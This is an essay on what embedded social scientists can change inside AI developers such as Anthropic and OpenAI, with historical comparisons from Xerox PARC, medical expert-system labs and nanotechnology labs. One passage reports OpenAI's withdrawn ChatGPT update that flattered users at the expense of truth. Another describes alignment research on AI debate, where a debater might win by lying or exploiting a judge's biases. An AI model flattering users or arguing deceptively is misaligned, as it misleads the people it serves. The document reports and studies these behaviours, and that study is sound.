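# What embedded social scientists can and cannot do inside AI developers

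## Who are the social scientists inside AI developers?

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft. Most of their researchers and engineers work on the models themselves. A much smaller number study what people ask the models for, how the answers affect their work and opinions, and whether some of them come to harm. Others decide how a model should answer, for instance how warm its tone should be or when it should refuse. How much say these people have in technical decisions is disputed and varies a good deal from case to case.

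An embedded social scientist uses the methods of social science to study people while working inside an organisation that builds technology, either as an employee or as a long-term guest. Anthropologists began taking such posts in computing laboratories in the 1970s, and social scientists later joined biology and nanotechnology laboratories. The anthropologists brought ethnography, which involves observing people in their own setting for long periods and talking with them. An ethnographer might spend months on a hospital ward watching how nurses use a piece of software before recommending any change to it.

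The definition depends on a person's work rather than their degree. It includes a computer scientist who measures how people rely on a chatbot for comfort. Strictly, it excludes a philosopher who drafts principles for the chatbot's character, because she isn't studying anyone, though she may have far more effect on the responses users read. Few people in today's AI teams trained as anthropologists or sociologists, so lessons from the older laboratories only partly apply.

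### The kinds of post

These jobs differ in who chooses the research questions and how closely the person works with the model. An in-house research team studies users and society, picks many of its own topics and publishes some of the results. A product user researcher interviews and tests users of one product to improve it, and the results usually stay inside the company.

A model behavior designer helps decide and test how a model should respond, including its tone, values and refusals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, took such a job at Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he described the work as helping to design the "character/constitution/spec" of Claude, the company's model. The constitution is a written statement of how Claude should act and why. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team that studies the risks of its models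 also develops and implements Claude's "ideal persona", so the people who shape its character work close to its training.

Policy researchers work less directly on the model. They study the effects of AI for governments, or help the company argue its case to them. Anthropic has a separate Public Policy organisation for subjects, such as export controls, on which it already has "defined priorities and perspectives". Other social scientists are academics on leave, who keep a university chair to return to, or outside assessors, who work for another organisation but have enough access to check the developer's claims about its models.

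### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a useful guide to where any of these people could intervene. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. It describes OpenAI's practice in the spring of 2025, and the details will differ elsewhere.

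Post-training turns a raw language model, which has learned from a great mass of text, into an assistant. Engineers first train the model on example answers, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once, for such things as correctness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. Somebody has to choose the relative weights of these signals, which shape the model's final behavior.

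The finished candidate then goes through evaluations, which are repeatable tests that score a model on a defined behavior or ability, such as mathematics, coding, personality or safety. Experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking with the candidate, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". If the candidate looks promising, the company runs an A/B test before launch, giving the new and old versions to different groups of users and comparing how often they press thumbs-up, which answers they prefer and how much they use the product.

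A test or objection is launch-blocking if it stops a release until someone resolves the problem. At OpenAI in early 2025, the launch-blocking evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track general progress, and it treated the designers' impressions as advice. In May 2025, it committed to treating personality and other behavior as launch-blocking too.

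A social scientist could in principle supply better example answers, argue for a different reward signal, write a new evaluation, take part in the hands-on testing or dispute the reading of an A/B test. Some of these openings are better than others. By the time of the A/B test, the company has a model it would like to release, and it weighs any objection against figures on how much users enjoy the model. The company decides what to build before any of these stages.

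### The call for experimenters in 2019

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by the OpenAI researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, is the best-known argument for bringing social scientists into this work. It concerns alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Irving and Askell argued that nobody can write down human values as a set of rules, so a natural method is to ask people many questions and train the system on their answers. But people have limited knowledge and many biases, and the quality of their answers depends partly on how researchers ask the questions. Whether the method works therefore depends partly on how people respond, which researchers can only learn by running experiments on people.

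Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy, but it might not be. A good judge could follow an argument she would never have found herself, while a judge with strong prejudices might reward whichever debater exploited them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves the judgment of people above some threshold of judging ability and worsens it for people below, but they did not know which side most people fall on.

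The AI systems of 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed putting people in all three roles. They had tried this informally. In one game, the two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won. A debate between experts on theoretical computer science went badly because the lay judge had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed. Even the layperson who sat through it believed the liar. In a second expert debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the truthful side. A few informal games are weak evidence about debate, but they are a good reason to hire people who design experiments professionally.

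OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, included a plan to hire social scientists full time. Irving and Askell listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields, but not anthropology or sociology. A computational cognitive scientist who fitted this description almost exactly later guessed, in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, that there were between zero and two such openings a year. Someone who had applied for one at DeepMind reported that the early rounds covered neural networks and coding, with no questions about research on human subjects.

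Irving and Askell also wrote that most social science tries to understand humans "in the wild", whereas they wanted something closer to engineering, in which the experimenter may train the judges and drop the poor ones. But after chatbots gained millions of users, developers most needed to understand how people behave in the wild.

### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

The clearest case of an in-house team is Anthropic's. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile in The Verge, traces the team back to Deep Ganguli, a former research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Esin Durmus, whose interests ranged from computer science to linguistics and persuasion, joined him in February 2023, a month before Claude's release. Saffron Huang came in 2024 from a nonprofit she had founded to give the public a say in AI. Another member, Kunal Handa,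 had been a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts. By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000.

At first they tested models before release and tried to guess how people would use them. Once Claude had real users, guessing was no longer good enough, so the team built Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics while protecting users' privacy.

The team's link to leadership is Ganguli, who meets monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, but does not speak regularly with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Managers seldom assign the team's projects, which gives its members unusual freedom to choose their questions but also means that colleagues don't always know what they are doing. The work is subject to publication review, the employer's right to approve, change, delay or stop what its researchers publish. Ganguli and his colleagues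 told Field that they felt well supported, but most of them also said they would like the company to use their research more to improve its models and products.

In March 2026 Anthropic combined its Societal Impacts team with its economic researchers and the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, to form the Anthropic Institute. Co-founder Jack Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit. Its stated goal is to tell the world what the company learns as it builds its systems. The change gives the social scientists a co-founder as their head and an audience outside the company, but it doesn't obviously bring them closer to model training.

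Anthropic seems to be trying to keep the two connected. One of the Institute's first hires, Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, is responsible for connecting the economic work to "model training and development". In the same month, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (Anthropic, 2026), a job advertisement, described a role that would "close the loop" between observing Claude's behavior and improving the model. The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May says the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", for example by leading the company to release data it would otherwise have kept back or to change how it releases technology. The agenda also names the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to the long-term benefit of humanity, as a user of the Institute's work. These are promises so far, and only Anthropic's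 later conduct can show whether it keeps them.

In the advertisement, Anthropic required experience with machine learning systems, so an anthropologist with ten years of fieldwork and no programming would have had little chance. Earlier research on societal impacts was "a plus but not required". The company wanted people who could take direction rather than pursue an agenda of their own, and offered between $350,000 and $850,000 a year.

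Yet the team increasingly talks to people. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews about how AI was changing their jobs. To interview more people, Anthropic built a tool that has Claude conduct the interviews, and tried it on 1,250 professionals. Nearly 81,000 users took part in a later study, which Anthropic describes as the largest qualitative study of its kind.

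No ethnographer could reach that many people. But an interview records what people say about their lives, while an ethnographer stays long enough to see where that differs from what they do. This matters because usage data are also weakest at showing what people do outside the chat. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that the team sees conversations but not what users then do with the answers, so it must "sort of guess" at the effect on society. Tiku (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time, had to explain to policymakers that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT show only part of that worker's job.

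### The other companies, and whom they hire

Field found no direct counterpart to the Societal Impacts team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other main competitors. They have only parts of one. OpenAI has an economic research group under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University, and the model designers who do the hands-on testing. Google DeepMind employs several philosophers, including Iason Gabriel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Arianna Manzini, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). Readers of that blog added Lisa Miracchi Titus, who gave up a tenured post at the University of Pennsylvania and works on AI policy at Meta, and Ken Archer, a doctoral student in philosophy who works on responsible AI at Microsoft. The list covers individuals and doesn't show how much authority they have.

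Economists have been the most prominent recruits of 2026. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, while Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic, all three on leave from their universities. Tiku connects the hiring to public anxiety about jobs, and observes that a company that recruits a professor also gains some of an outside expert's authority. Philosophers have been almost as prominent. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported for NPR in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that a growing number of laboratories were hiring them. In July Harvey Lederman of the University of Texas announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character".

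Anthropologists and sociologists are harder to find, though there have been some. The anthropologist Mary Gray studied the hidden pieceworkers behind AI systems while working at Microsoft Research, and the sociologist Alex Hanna worked in Google's Ethical AI team until 2022. This evidence may undercount them, since a philosophy blog will naturally turn up philosophers, and product user researchers, who are more likely to be anthropologists, rarely make the news. Still, job requirements also suggest that they are rarer. A commenter at Daily Nous who was about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance had found that most jobs at AI firms called for hands-on programming.

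All of these people make up a small share of the developers' staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone working to make AI safe, a much wider group, might fit on one transatlantic flight. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted vacancies in early March. Research of every kind made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Vacancies show hiring plans rather than current staff, but these suggest that sales is growing faster than research.

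### How far a finding gets

Headcount is a poor guide to influence in any case, since one person with the right to stop a launch may count for more than fifty who publish. A better measure is how far a given finding travelled:

1. Someone with authority over the model or product heard it.
2. The company measured it, for example by turning a worry about flattery into an evaluation.
3. It changed a model or a product.
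4. It stopped or delayed a launch.
5. It changed what the company chose to build.

A finding can skip a step on this scale. A tester's unease, for example, might delay a release before anyone has found a way to measure the problem. A finding can also become famous without advancing on this scale, if legislators and journalists read the paper but the developer trains its next model the same way as the last.

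When a company listens politely to its social scientists' findings but never acts on them, it may be sidelining them. Sidelining means keeping what social scientists learn from affecting decisions, whether the company retains them or removes them. Co-optation, in which the company absorbs its critics and gains legitimacy from them without changing course, is harder to spot because from outside it can look just like a busy, well-published research team.

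Assigning credit is difficult even for people with full access. OpenAI says its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in a single update. When the new model behaves differently, it can be unclear which adjustment was responsible, let alone whose finding led to it. An idea can also come from more than one person. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest that his team study the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do so. The result was the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude at work. An outsider who saw only the message or spoke only to the team would credit just one of them.

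Outsiders seldom see the messages. When Field visited Anthropic, public relations staff stayed with her throughout and refused her request to see the team's desks or a photograph of them. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from people with a stake in it: companies protecting their reputations, employees who hold shares, and former employees with a grievance or a new venture. Ganguli's statement that he had "never felt not supported" in four years may well be true, but it would have been hard for him to tell a reporter otherwise with the company's press officers in the room. OpenAI's admission that releasing its sycophantic update was "the wrong call" is more credible because it was embarrassing to make.

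## What did the first anthropologists in computing laboratories change?

The longest record of social scientists working inside a computing company comes from the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, which Xerox opened in California in 1970 to work out what the office of the future would look like. Most of the anthropologists who worked there have left, so they can write about Xerox more freely than staff at Anthropic or OpenAI can write about their employers. But they are recalling events from decades ago and sometimes disagree about dates and numbers.

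### The summer studies of 1976 and 1977

The first invitation came from Jeff Rulifson, a computer scientist who managed PARC's Office Research Group. His group was designing systems to move office work from paper to computers, and he disliked the models of office work that consulting firms were selling to Xerox. Word processors had already caused trouble in offices, and Rulifson suspected their designers had thought about one person at one machine and forgotten how people work together.

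Lucy Suchman, in *Consuming Anthropology*, recounts how he knocked on doors at the University of California, Berkeley. There he met Eleanor Wynn, a graduate student in linguistic anthropology, who took a contract for the summer of 1976. Szymanski and Whalen, in *Work Practice Analysis at Xerox*, a history by two of the company's later researchers, count six interns that year. The next summer, three graduate students spent six weeks in Xerox's branch sales offices, studying the informal procedures and relationships behind customer service.

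Hardly anyone at Xerox welcomed the students. Branch managers were under pressure to be productive and expected the students to get in the way. They also feared that the students would report staff who weren't following official procedures. Rulifson's side got access by going to senior managers, who then "advised" the branches to cooperate. The computer scientists at PARC, who were doing their own study of how paper moved through the same office, worried that the two projects would become entangled. Browner and Chibnik (1979) add in *Anthropological Research for a Computer Manufacturing Company* that the company was reluctant to pay for research that might never be profitable, and feared that the fieldwork would hurt sales or that the findings would leak.

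The students reported that clerks constantly had to make their own decisions, and that the office depended on good relations between people such as sales and customer service representatives. Rulifson mainly wanted to show that "this crazy project" was possible. He boasted that Xerox's chief competitor had managed nothing better than an industrial psychologist. Suchman describes no resulting change to the office system that Xerox was about to test at the same site, so the findings were heard but probably went no further on the five-step scale of influence. The summer studies did bring in more anthropologists. Wynn stayed to write her thesis and took on Suchman, another Berkeley student, as a research assistant.

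### Filming experts at the copier

Suchman became an intern at PARC in 1979, while working on her doctorate in anthropology. The computer scientists around her assumed that routine office work was ready for automation, because both offices and computers follow procedures. She tested this by sitting with the staff of PARC's accounting office as they processed expense reports.

The written procedures turned out to describe the finished file more than the steps for producing it. Any file might be audited, so each had to show that everything had been done properly, but the clerk decided how to do the work. MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998) gives an example: a clerk might ship goods on a customer's word that the paperwork was coming, and complete the forms later. A program that enforced the official order would have slowed the office down and made customers angrier.

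In the interview *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions*, Suchman (2000) recalled that this argument delighted office automation researchers. It gave them a reason to move from automating procedures to building knowledge-based systems, which some of them already wanted to do. The argument's usefulness to them probably helped her more than the quality of the fieldwork did.

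Her best-known study began after customers complained that Xerox's 8200 copier, which the company had advertised as easy to use, was too complicated. Henderson (2025) recounts in *Xerox Operability Project* that a manager from Xerox's service division brought the problem to PARC in December 1980. John Seely Brown, then a research manager at PARC, assigned it to Suchman and to Austin Henderson, a computer scientist. They decided to watch people using copiers rather than build and test new control panels.

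The researchers first observed the machine in ordinary use at Stanford University and a nearby research institute. They then had one installed in an office at PARC, where people came by appointment from March to May 1981 with copying jobs of their own. Some worked together, and the researchers encouraged them to think aloud, so they explained their confusion as they went. The researchers recorded the sessions on video.

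In one film, Ron Kaplan, a well-known computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, try to make double-sided copies. They huddle over the instructions while single-sided copies pile up beside them, and after an hour they give up. When Brown showed the film to senior managers in 1982, one executive scoffed that the pair must have come "off the loading dock". Choosing these two made the film much more persuasive, since nobody could blame the customers once they knew who the men were. When Suchman showed the footage to the engineers in Rochester, New York, she was careful to present it as evidence of how hard their problem was rather than of their failure.

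Meanwhile, some of her colleagues were trying to solve the problem with AI. They built an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, to coach users at the copier. The program worked out the user's goal, such as two-sided copies of a hundred-page paper, chose a plan for reaching it, and was meant to track the user's progress through the steps. But it could detect very little of what the user was doing. When someone misunderstood an instruction, the program had no good way to detect the mistake and kept interpreting their actions as steps in its plan.

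Suchman made this the subject of her dissertation, which became the book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She accepted that people make plans, but argued that they can't settle in advance how a plan applies to the situation in front of them, so they have to keep working that out as they act. Users will therefore always have to do some work to make sense of an unfamiliar machine, though a better interface could reduce the difficulty, and the 8200 certainly needed one.

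Chatbots are far better at conversation than the copier coach was, but they still have only limited access to the user's situation. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has found that people who study chatbots have limited access to it too.

### What became of the copier study

Xerox did change its copiers. The 8200 flashed error codes that users looked up on cards attached to the machine, while later models had a display that showed where the problem was. According to MIT Technology Review, the friendlier interface helped cut the average time to clear a paper jam from 28 minutes to under one. It's hard to say how much of that improvement the films caused, since engineers also had plenty of customer complaints to guide them.

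Henderson's influence on the products is easier to trace. He found that the copier designers in Rochester drew their control panels as storyboards and needed about a year to try a new version. He built Trillium, a tool that let them make working panels without knowing how to program. Xerox used it on many projects, including the DocuTech, its first digital copier. Szymanski and Whalen record that the anthropologist Jeanette Blomberg studied the community of designers who used the tool. The copier project reached the third step on the scale of influence, a changed product, and a computer scientist did much of the work to get it there.

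The copiers that Suchman studied already had the big green start button, as PARC itself pointed out in UX Magazine's *Busting the Myth of the Giant Green Button*. In the simpler, popular version of the story, Xerox invents the button after Suchman films office workers struggling with a copier and the engineers have a revelation.

Her argument was in fact directed against it. Xerox's television advertising had suggested that pressing the green button was all anyone needed to know. In 2005 a Business Week reporter asked her whether the legend was true, and Suchman (2007), in *Anthropology as ‘Brand’*, reproduces her answer. The button "masked the labor" of becoming familiar with the machine. Selling technology as though nobody needed time to learn it was a false economy, and front-line workers usually paid for it. The reporter thanked her and asked whether she could offer one clear example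 of a product that her work had improved. (She also told him that the 8200 came out in the late 1980s, which must be a slip, given Henderson's timeline and the screenings of 1982.)

His question is reasonable to ask of a company's research, but it leaves out what Suchman was trying to change. Xerox's engineers could respond to the finding that people got stuck by improving the display. To act on her conclusion, Xerox would have had to stop promising that its machines needed no learning, and she gives no sign that it did. People at Xerox heard her conclusion but did little about it. It had much more effect outside the company, on the study of how people use computers and on AI researchers such as Phil Agre and David Chapman, who were already attacking the planning model on technical grounds. Suchman thinks she "put a little monkey wrench into the works" of AI but didn't destroy the illusion.

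### Building for a bridge team

By the mid-1980s Suchman wanted to study technology where people worked. A grant from the furniture company Steelcase paid for about three years of research on ground operations at San Jose airport. In 1989, towards the end of that project, she formed the Work Practice and Technology group. It had four anthropologists (Suchman, Blomberg, Brigitte Jordan and Julian Orr) and two computer scientists (David Levy and Randall Trigg).

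The computer scientists made a great difference because they let the group show people a working system instead of a list of recommendations. At a Silicon Valley law firm, for example, the researchers questioned the division between lawyers, who supposedly did the knowledge work, and the temporary staff who coded documents for big cases. They found that coding took a good deal of judgment and that lawyers did plenty of tedious searching. Trigg and his colleagues then built one lawyer a search tool for 862 documents from his filing cabinet, with small page images he could recognise by their layout.

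Their most ambitious attempt was with the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans). For about two years the group worked with a team of civil engineers who were designing a bridge across the Carquinez Strait, near San Francisco. The engineers kept their letters, permits, reports and maps in three-ring binders. The researchers followed the engineers to meetings, watched how they filed and looked for documents, and worked with them to design an electronic version of the project files. By August 1999 it held about 2,000 documents, and the team was adding new ones as they came in.

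Caltrans and the Xerox group did not pay each other. Caltrans gave its engineers' time and the Xerox group gave its own, which left both sides free to experiment. This puzzled some managers at Xerox, who thought such a large customer should be paying. Getting Xerox to donate even a scanner and a computer took considerable effort.

The method, called participatory design, came from Scandinavia, where academic computer scientists had worked with trade unions to design systems together with the workers who would use them. Its purposes included workplace democracy and a better quality of working life. The group played down these political values when presenting the method to Xerox. Suchman says that they emphasised "potentially superior design outcomes" instead, meaning systems that suited the work better. She considers the strategy fruitful. But managers who had accepted participatory design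 as a way to build better products had made no commitment to giving workers a say, and would have no reason to keep the method once another looked cheaper.

The Caltrans project made some progress toward commercial use. PARC filed for patents on its image search and summary features in late 1997, and the division that made office machines hoped to use such technology in its products. But Suchman describes being repeatedly disappointed by product staff. They would see a prototype, become tremendously excited, say that everyone must work together, "and then they disappear", often because Xerox had moved them to a different job. She also rejected the usual complaint that ethnography is too slow for product development. Her group was always waiting for Xerox products to put into its prototypes, and eventually had to find ways around them.

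The fieldwork shaped a system that a team of engineers used, but there is no good evidence that its influence within Xerox got past the first step. PARC's distance from the product divisions was part of the reason. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect here, because someone who works alongside the people training a model can reach them more directly, though a reorganisation can still remove the one colleague who was listening.

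### The technicians' stories and Eureka

Julian Orr, an anthropologist and former technician, studied the people who repaired Xerox's copiers. Managers expected them to follow the manual. Orr found that they treated it as one resource among several because individual machines were "quite idiosyncratic" and new kinds of failure kept appearing, as he put it in a passage quoted by Works in Progress.

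When the facts about a broken machine didn't fit together, Xerox technicians told each other stories about similar cases until they found an explanation. They also swapped these "war stories" over lunch, which spread what they had learned and showed who was good at the job. Many of the stories were as much about the customer as the copier. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007), a study of how Xerox's published accounts of the technicians changed over time, reports that one of the company's first reactions was to put up posters telling them not to waste time on war stories.

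Orr proposed giving the technicians two-way radios so they could keep talking when they were apart. A trial began in Denver in 1992. He deliberately gave no radios to managers, who might have used them for surveillance. Managers then began to consider employing fewer technicians to pay for the radios, and buying radios with fewer functions to save more money. By 1998 all of Xerox's American service representatives had radios or mobile phones. This counts as the third step, since the technicians' equipment changed, though Orr saw the trial losing its purpose while it was still running.

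Eureka, a shared database of repair tips, was a much bigger success. It began in France under Olivier Raiman, a computer scientist at PARC. A technician submitted a tip, other experts checked it, and the database published it under the author's name. In a large field trial in 1995, Eureka saved 5 to 10 percent in parts and labour. By the end of 1997, French technicians were consulting it 7,000 times a month, and about a fifth of them had contributed an approved tip. Xerox extended it to 1,500 technicians in Canada in 1997 and was bringing it to 12,000 in the United States by mid-1998. KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* describes how technicians in Brazil were about to replace a $40,000 machine when a tip from Canada led them to a faulty 90-cent connector.

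There is little evidence that Eureka came out of Orr's research, though writers often present it that way. MIT Technology Review says only that his work "helped inspire" it. Szymanski and Whalen, who had good reason to credit an anthropologist, say that Raiman discovered the informal knowledge sharing behind Eureka. Whalen and Bobrow's *Communal knowledge sharing* (2011) describes how the project began as an expert system to help technicians diagnose faults. The developers then watched technicians at work and saw that they needed help with new problems, for which they were inventing their own solutions, rather than with problems already documented.

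Orr had been making a similar point in the same building for years, and some of it probably reached the developers. Still, the safest reading is that he helped make the idea respectable and that Raiman's team rediscovered it in the field. Raiman was arguably acting as an embedded social scientist, since the definition depends on the work rather than the degree. His team's observations reached the fifth step, at least within one project, because they changed what the team decided to build.

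Cox points out that the database left out much of Orr's finding. The stories Orr studied were spoken, and several people created them together. Eureka's tips are written entries, each with a problem, a cause and a solution, and they have no place for how to handle an anxious customer. This doesn't make Eureka a failure. Savings on parts are very easy to count, though, and a company will find it easier to adopt the part of a social finding that it can store and count.

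Senior managers did not lead the effort either. American managers long doubted that technicians knew anything worth recording, and in Canada the Eureka software first spread from hand to hand on floppy disks, without official approval. When management finally backed Eureka, it demanded that the software be introduced so quickly that the developers had to cut short their work with the technicians.

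### Forsythe and the builders of medical expert systems

Diana Forsythe, another anthropologist, saw the same kind of omission while working closer to the AI researchers. From 1986 until her death in 1997, she studied people who built expert systems, many of them for medicine. She worked in university laboratories, sometimes as an observer and sometimes as a member of the project staff.

The builders, known as knowledge engineers, interviewed a specialist such as a physician and turned the answers into rules for a program. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe argued that these engineers thought of knowledge as explicit, held in one expert's head, and equally true everywhere. They tended to leave out what experts do without being able to explain it, and what people know only because they work in a particular place. Yet when she and her colleagues observed hospital doctors, they found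 that much of the information the doctors needed was informal and local. Forsythe thought these omissions helped explain why expert systems could fail badly on cases just outside their rules.

The knowledge engineers left out similar things when they described their own work. When she asked, they talked about solving problems and writing code. They also spent a lot of the day in meetings, on the telephone and keeping the laboratory running, but they didn't count this as real work. It is not very surprising that they overlooked the same sort of activity in a clinic.

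Forsythe had a chance to affect a design when she joined a project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. Fieldworkers sat in on consultations and interviewed people with migraine, and the designers drew on what they learned. But the team had defined the problem as patients' lack of medical information before the fieldwork began. In *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), Forsythe concluded that the prototype still reflected the doctors' view of what patients should know, even though its designers wanted to give patients more power. Her findings reached the third step in a research prototype but came too late for the fifth.

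She also had trouble convincing colleagues that her work was difficult. Fieldwork looked to them like chatting to people and writing down what they said. *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, an essay published in 1999, after her death, describes technical and medical colleagues who assumed that anyone could do fieldwork and that insiders were especially well qualified. Forsythe replied that insiders are most likely to miss what everyone in their setting takes for granted, and that asking people what they do is a poor substitute for watching them.

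Good results may make this problem worse. Szymanski and Whalen write of their own profession that, when the job goes well, "our insights are obvious in retrospect". An engineer who hears an obvious insight may well conclude that he could have had it himself. Anthropic's advertisement for its Societal Impacts team, which listed earlier research on the subject as optional, may show a mild trace of this attitude.

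### How the room for criticism closed at PARC

For most of the 1980s, nobody at PARC expected the anthropologists and the computer scientists to agree. When Suchman arrived, researchers there took little or no interest in Xerox's share price. The anthropologists had the status of scientists at a centre for basic research, which let them keep up ties with universities and with the Scandinavian designers. Brown, who became PARC's director in 1990, was a powerful supporter of theirs.

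By the late 1990s, however, researchers discussed the share price and analysts' reports at every laboratory meeting. Managers now wanted scientists to judge the market for their ideas as well as develop them, a change Blomberg described in "Reinventing the Researcher as Entrepreneur". Suchman said in 1999 that she would gladly work with a strategy specialist but wasn't qualified to be one. People who kept to their existing research now seemed to be putting a "personal agenda" above the community. Someone told Suchman, who had spent two decades trying to bring about change, that she was resistant to it.

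The anthropologists' success also made criticism harder. Their laboratory was now called Knowledge and Practices, and their word "practice" had become official vocabulary. Suchman found that disagreement had been more acceptable when the anthropologists were openly arguing against their colleagues. Once everybody was supposed to share the same programme, questioning what "practice" meant looked like disloyalty. Although the share price came up constantly, nobody at the laboratory discussed the world economy or the financial markets critically. Colleagues regarded such criticism as naïve at best, and at worst as ungrateful to their funders.

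This is one person's account, and she was on the losing side. But Szymanski and Whalen, who stayed with Xerox's programme and admired it, describe a shift in the same direction, writing approvingly that studies of work became much more closely tied to design. Sociologists arrived at PARC around 1999 to lead more applied projects, and Xerox later taught some of the methods to its own consultants. The company still wanted people who could study work, but had less use for those who wanted to ask whom the new technology was for.

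*Work practice and technology* (Suchman, 2011) records that the Work Practice and Technology group disbanded in 2000. Suchman moved to a post at Lancaster University in England. Blomberg went to a consultancy and then to IBM, where she was still studying attempts to automate skilled work in 2018. Looking back on her career in Anthropology News that year, she thought she had nudged companies towards a broader view of human experience "in small but still important ways".

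## What happened when social scientists were placed in biology and nanotechnology laboratories?

Governments did more than companies to bring social scientists into biology and nanotechnology laboratories. Most of these laboratories were in universities, and the social scientists usually came as guests on research grants, not to improve a product. They were freer to criticise their hosts than Xerox's anthropologists had been, but their hosts had less reason to listen.

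The Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to sequence the whole human genome, had kept the two groups apart. It funded separate studies of the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Lawyers, ethicists and social scientists wrote about questions such as who should see a person's genetic data, while the geneticists did the sequencing. In *Bio-fabrication*, an anthropology thesis, Bennett (2011) mostly criticises this division of labour but credits bioethicists with practical achievements, including privacy rules for genomic data.

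Critics of ELSI usually complain that its researchers could only point out problems, often after the scientists had decided what to work on. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, adds that ELSI had little contact with the funding arrangements that shape research. When the US Congress funded nanotechnology in 2003, the law called for research on societal concerns to be integrated with the technical work "insofar as possible", so that this research could influence the direction of the technical work. It was not obvious how to do this.

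### Four questions about a decision

Erik Fisher wrote his doctorate on placing social scientists in laboratories. He was a humanities adviser to the engineering college at the University of Colorado, and he spent 33 months with one of its laboratories working out a method. At Arizona State University he expanded the method into a larger project called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR).

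In STIR, an outsider, usually a social scientist or philosopher, joins a laboratory for about twelve weeks. The visitor watches the work and regularly sits down with a researcher and a sheet of paper divided into four boxes:

- Opportunity: what decision does the researcher need to make?
- Considerations: what bears on it, such as cost, safety or the supervisor's wishes?
- Alternatives: what else could the researcher do?
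- Outcomes: which option does the researcher choose, and what is likely to follow?

They go back to earlier boxes as new answers turn up, since a new consideration may suggest an unlisted alternative. The visitor is supposed to ask questions without proposing answers or values. Many researchers at first deny that they make decisions. *STIR*, a progress report on the project (Fisher and Guston, 2012), describes how a genetics laboratory's director told Shannon Conley, a doctoral student in political science, "We don't really make decisions around here." Someone else in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" after going through the four boxes.

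Fisher's favourite example comes from his time in Colorado, which he described in a talk, *Laboratory Engagements* (2008). A doctoral researcher wanted to grow carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon, inside a quartz fibre. The tubes need a catalyst to grow, and the laboratory director's design specified ferrocene, an iron compound. The researcher happened to remark that ferrocene was "messy". Fisher followed up on the remark, and over several weeks they discussed the material's problems and possible replacements. At first the researcher couldn't think of an alternative, but then he suggested ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles.

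The ferrocene experiment failed, while the one with ferrofluid was "actually turning out to be something". The researcher's dissertation, finished in August 2007, reported nanotubes grown with ferrofluid inside fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres. He also changed how he disposed of materials and wrote safety rules. The case favours Fisher's approach, because the new catalyst was better for both the experiment and the environment. But Fisher worked closely with three researchers there, and only this one changed his practice. Because his experiment was failing, he might also have tried another catalyst without Fisher's help.

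### Thirty laboratories

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, then paid for a larger trial. Ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories in similar fields, usually in different countries. Because both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, the trial could show how the same approach fared in different places, but not what would have happened without a visitor.

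The project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. In his final report to the NSF, Fisher wrote that laboratory researchers came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the studies, deliberated more about values in 83 percent, and adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research in 66 percent.

The visitors were free to drop the four questions. In 22 studies they used the questions, often or occasionally, to structure their conversations, and 90 percent of those studies recorded a change in research practice. Half of the other eight studies recorded some discussion of social questions, but none of the eight recorded a change in practice, so merely having a social scientist around seems to have done very little.

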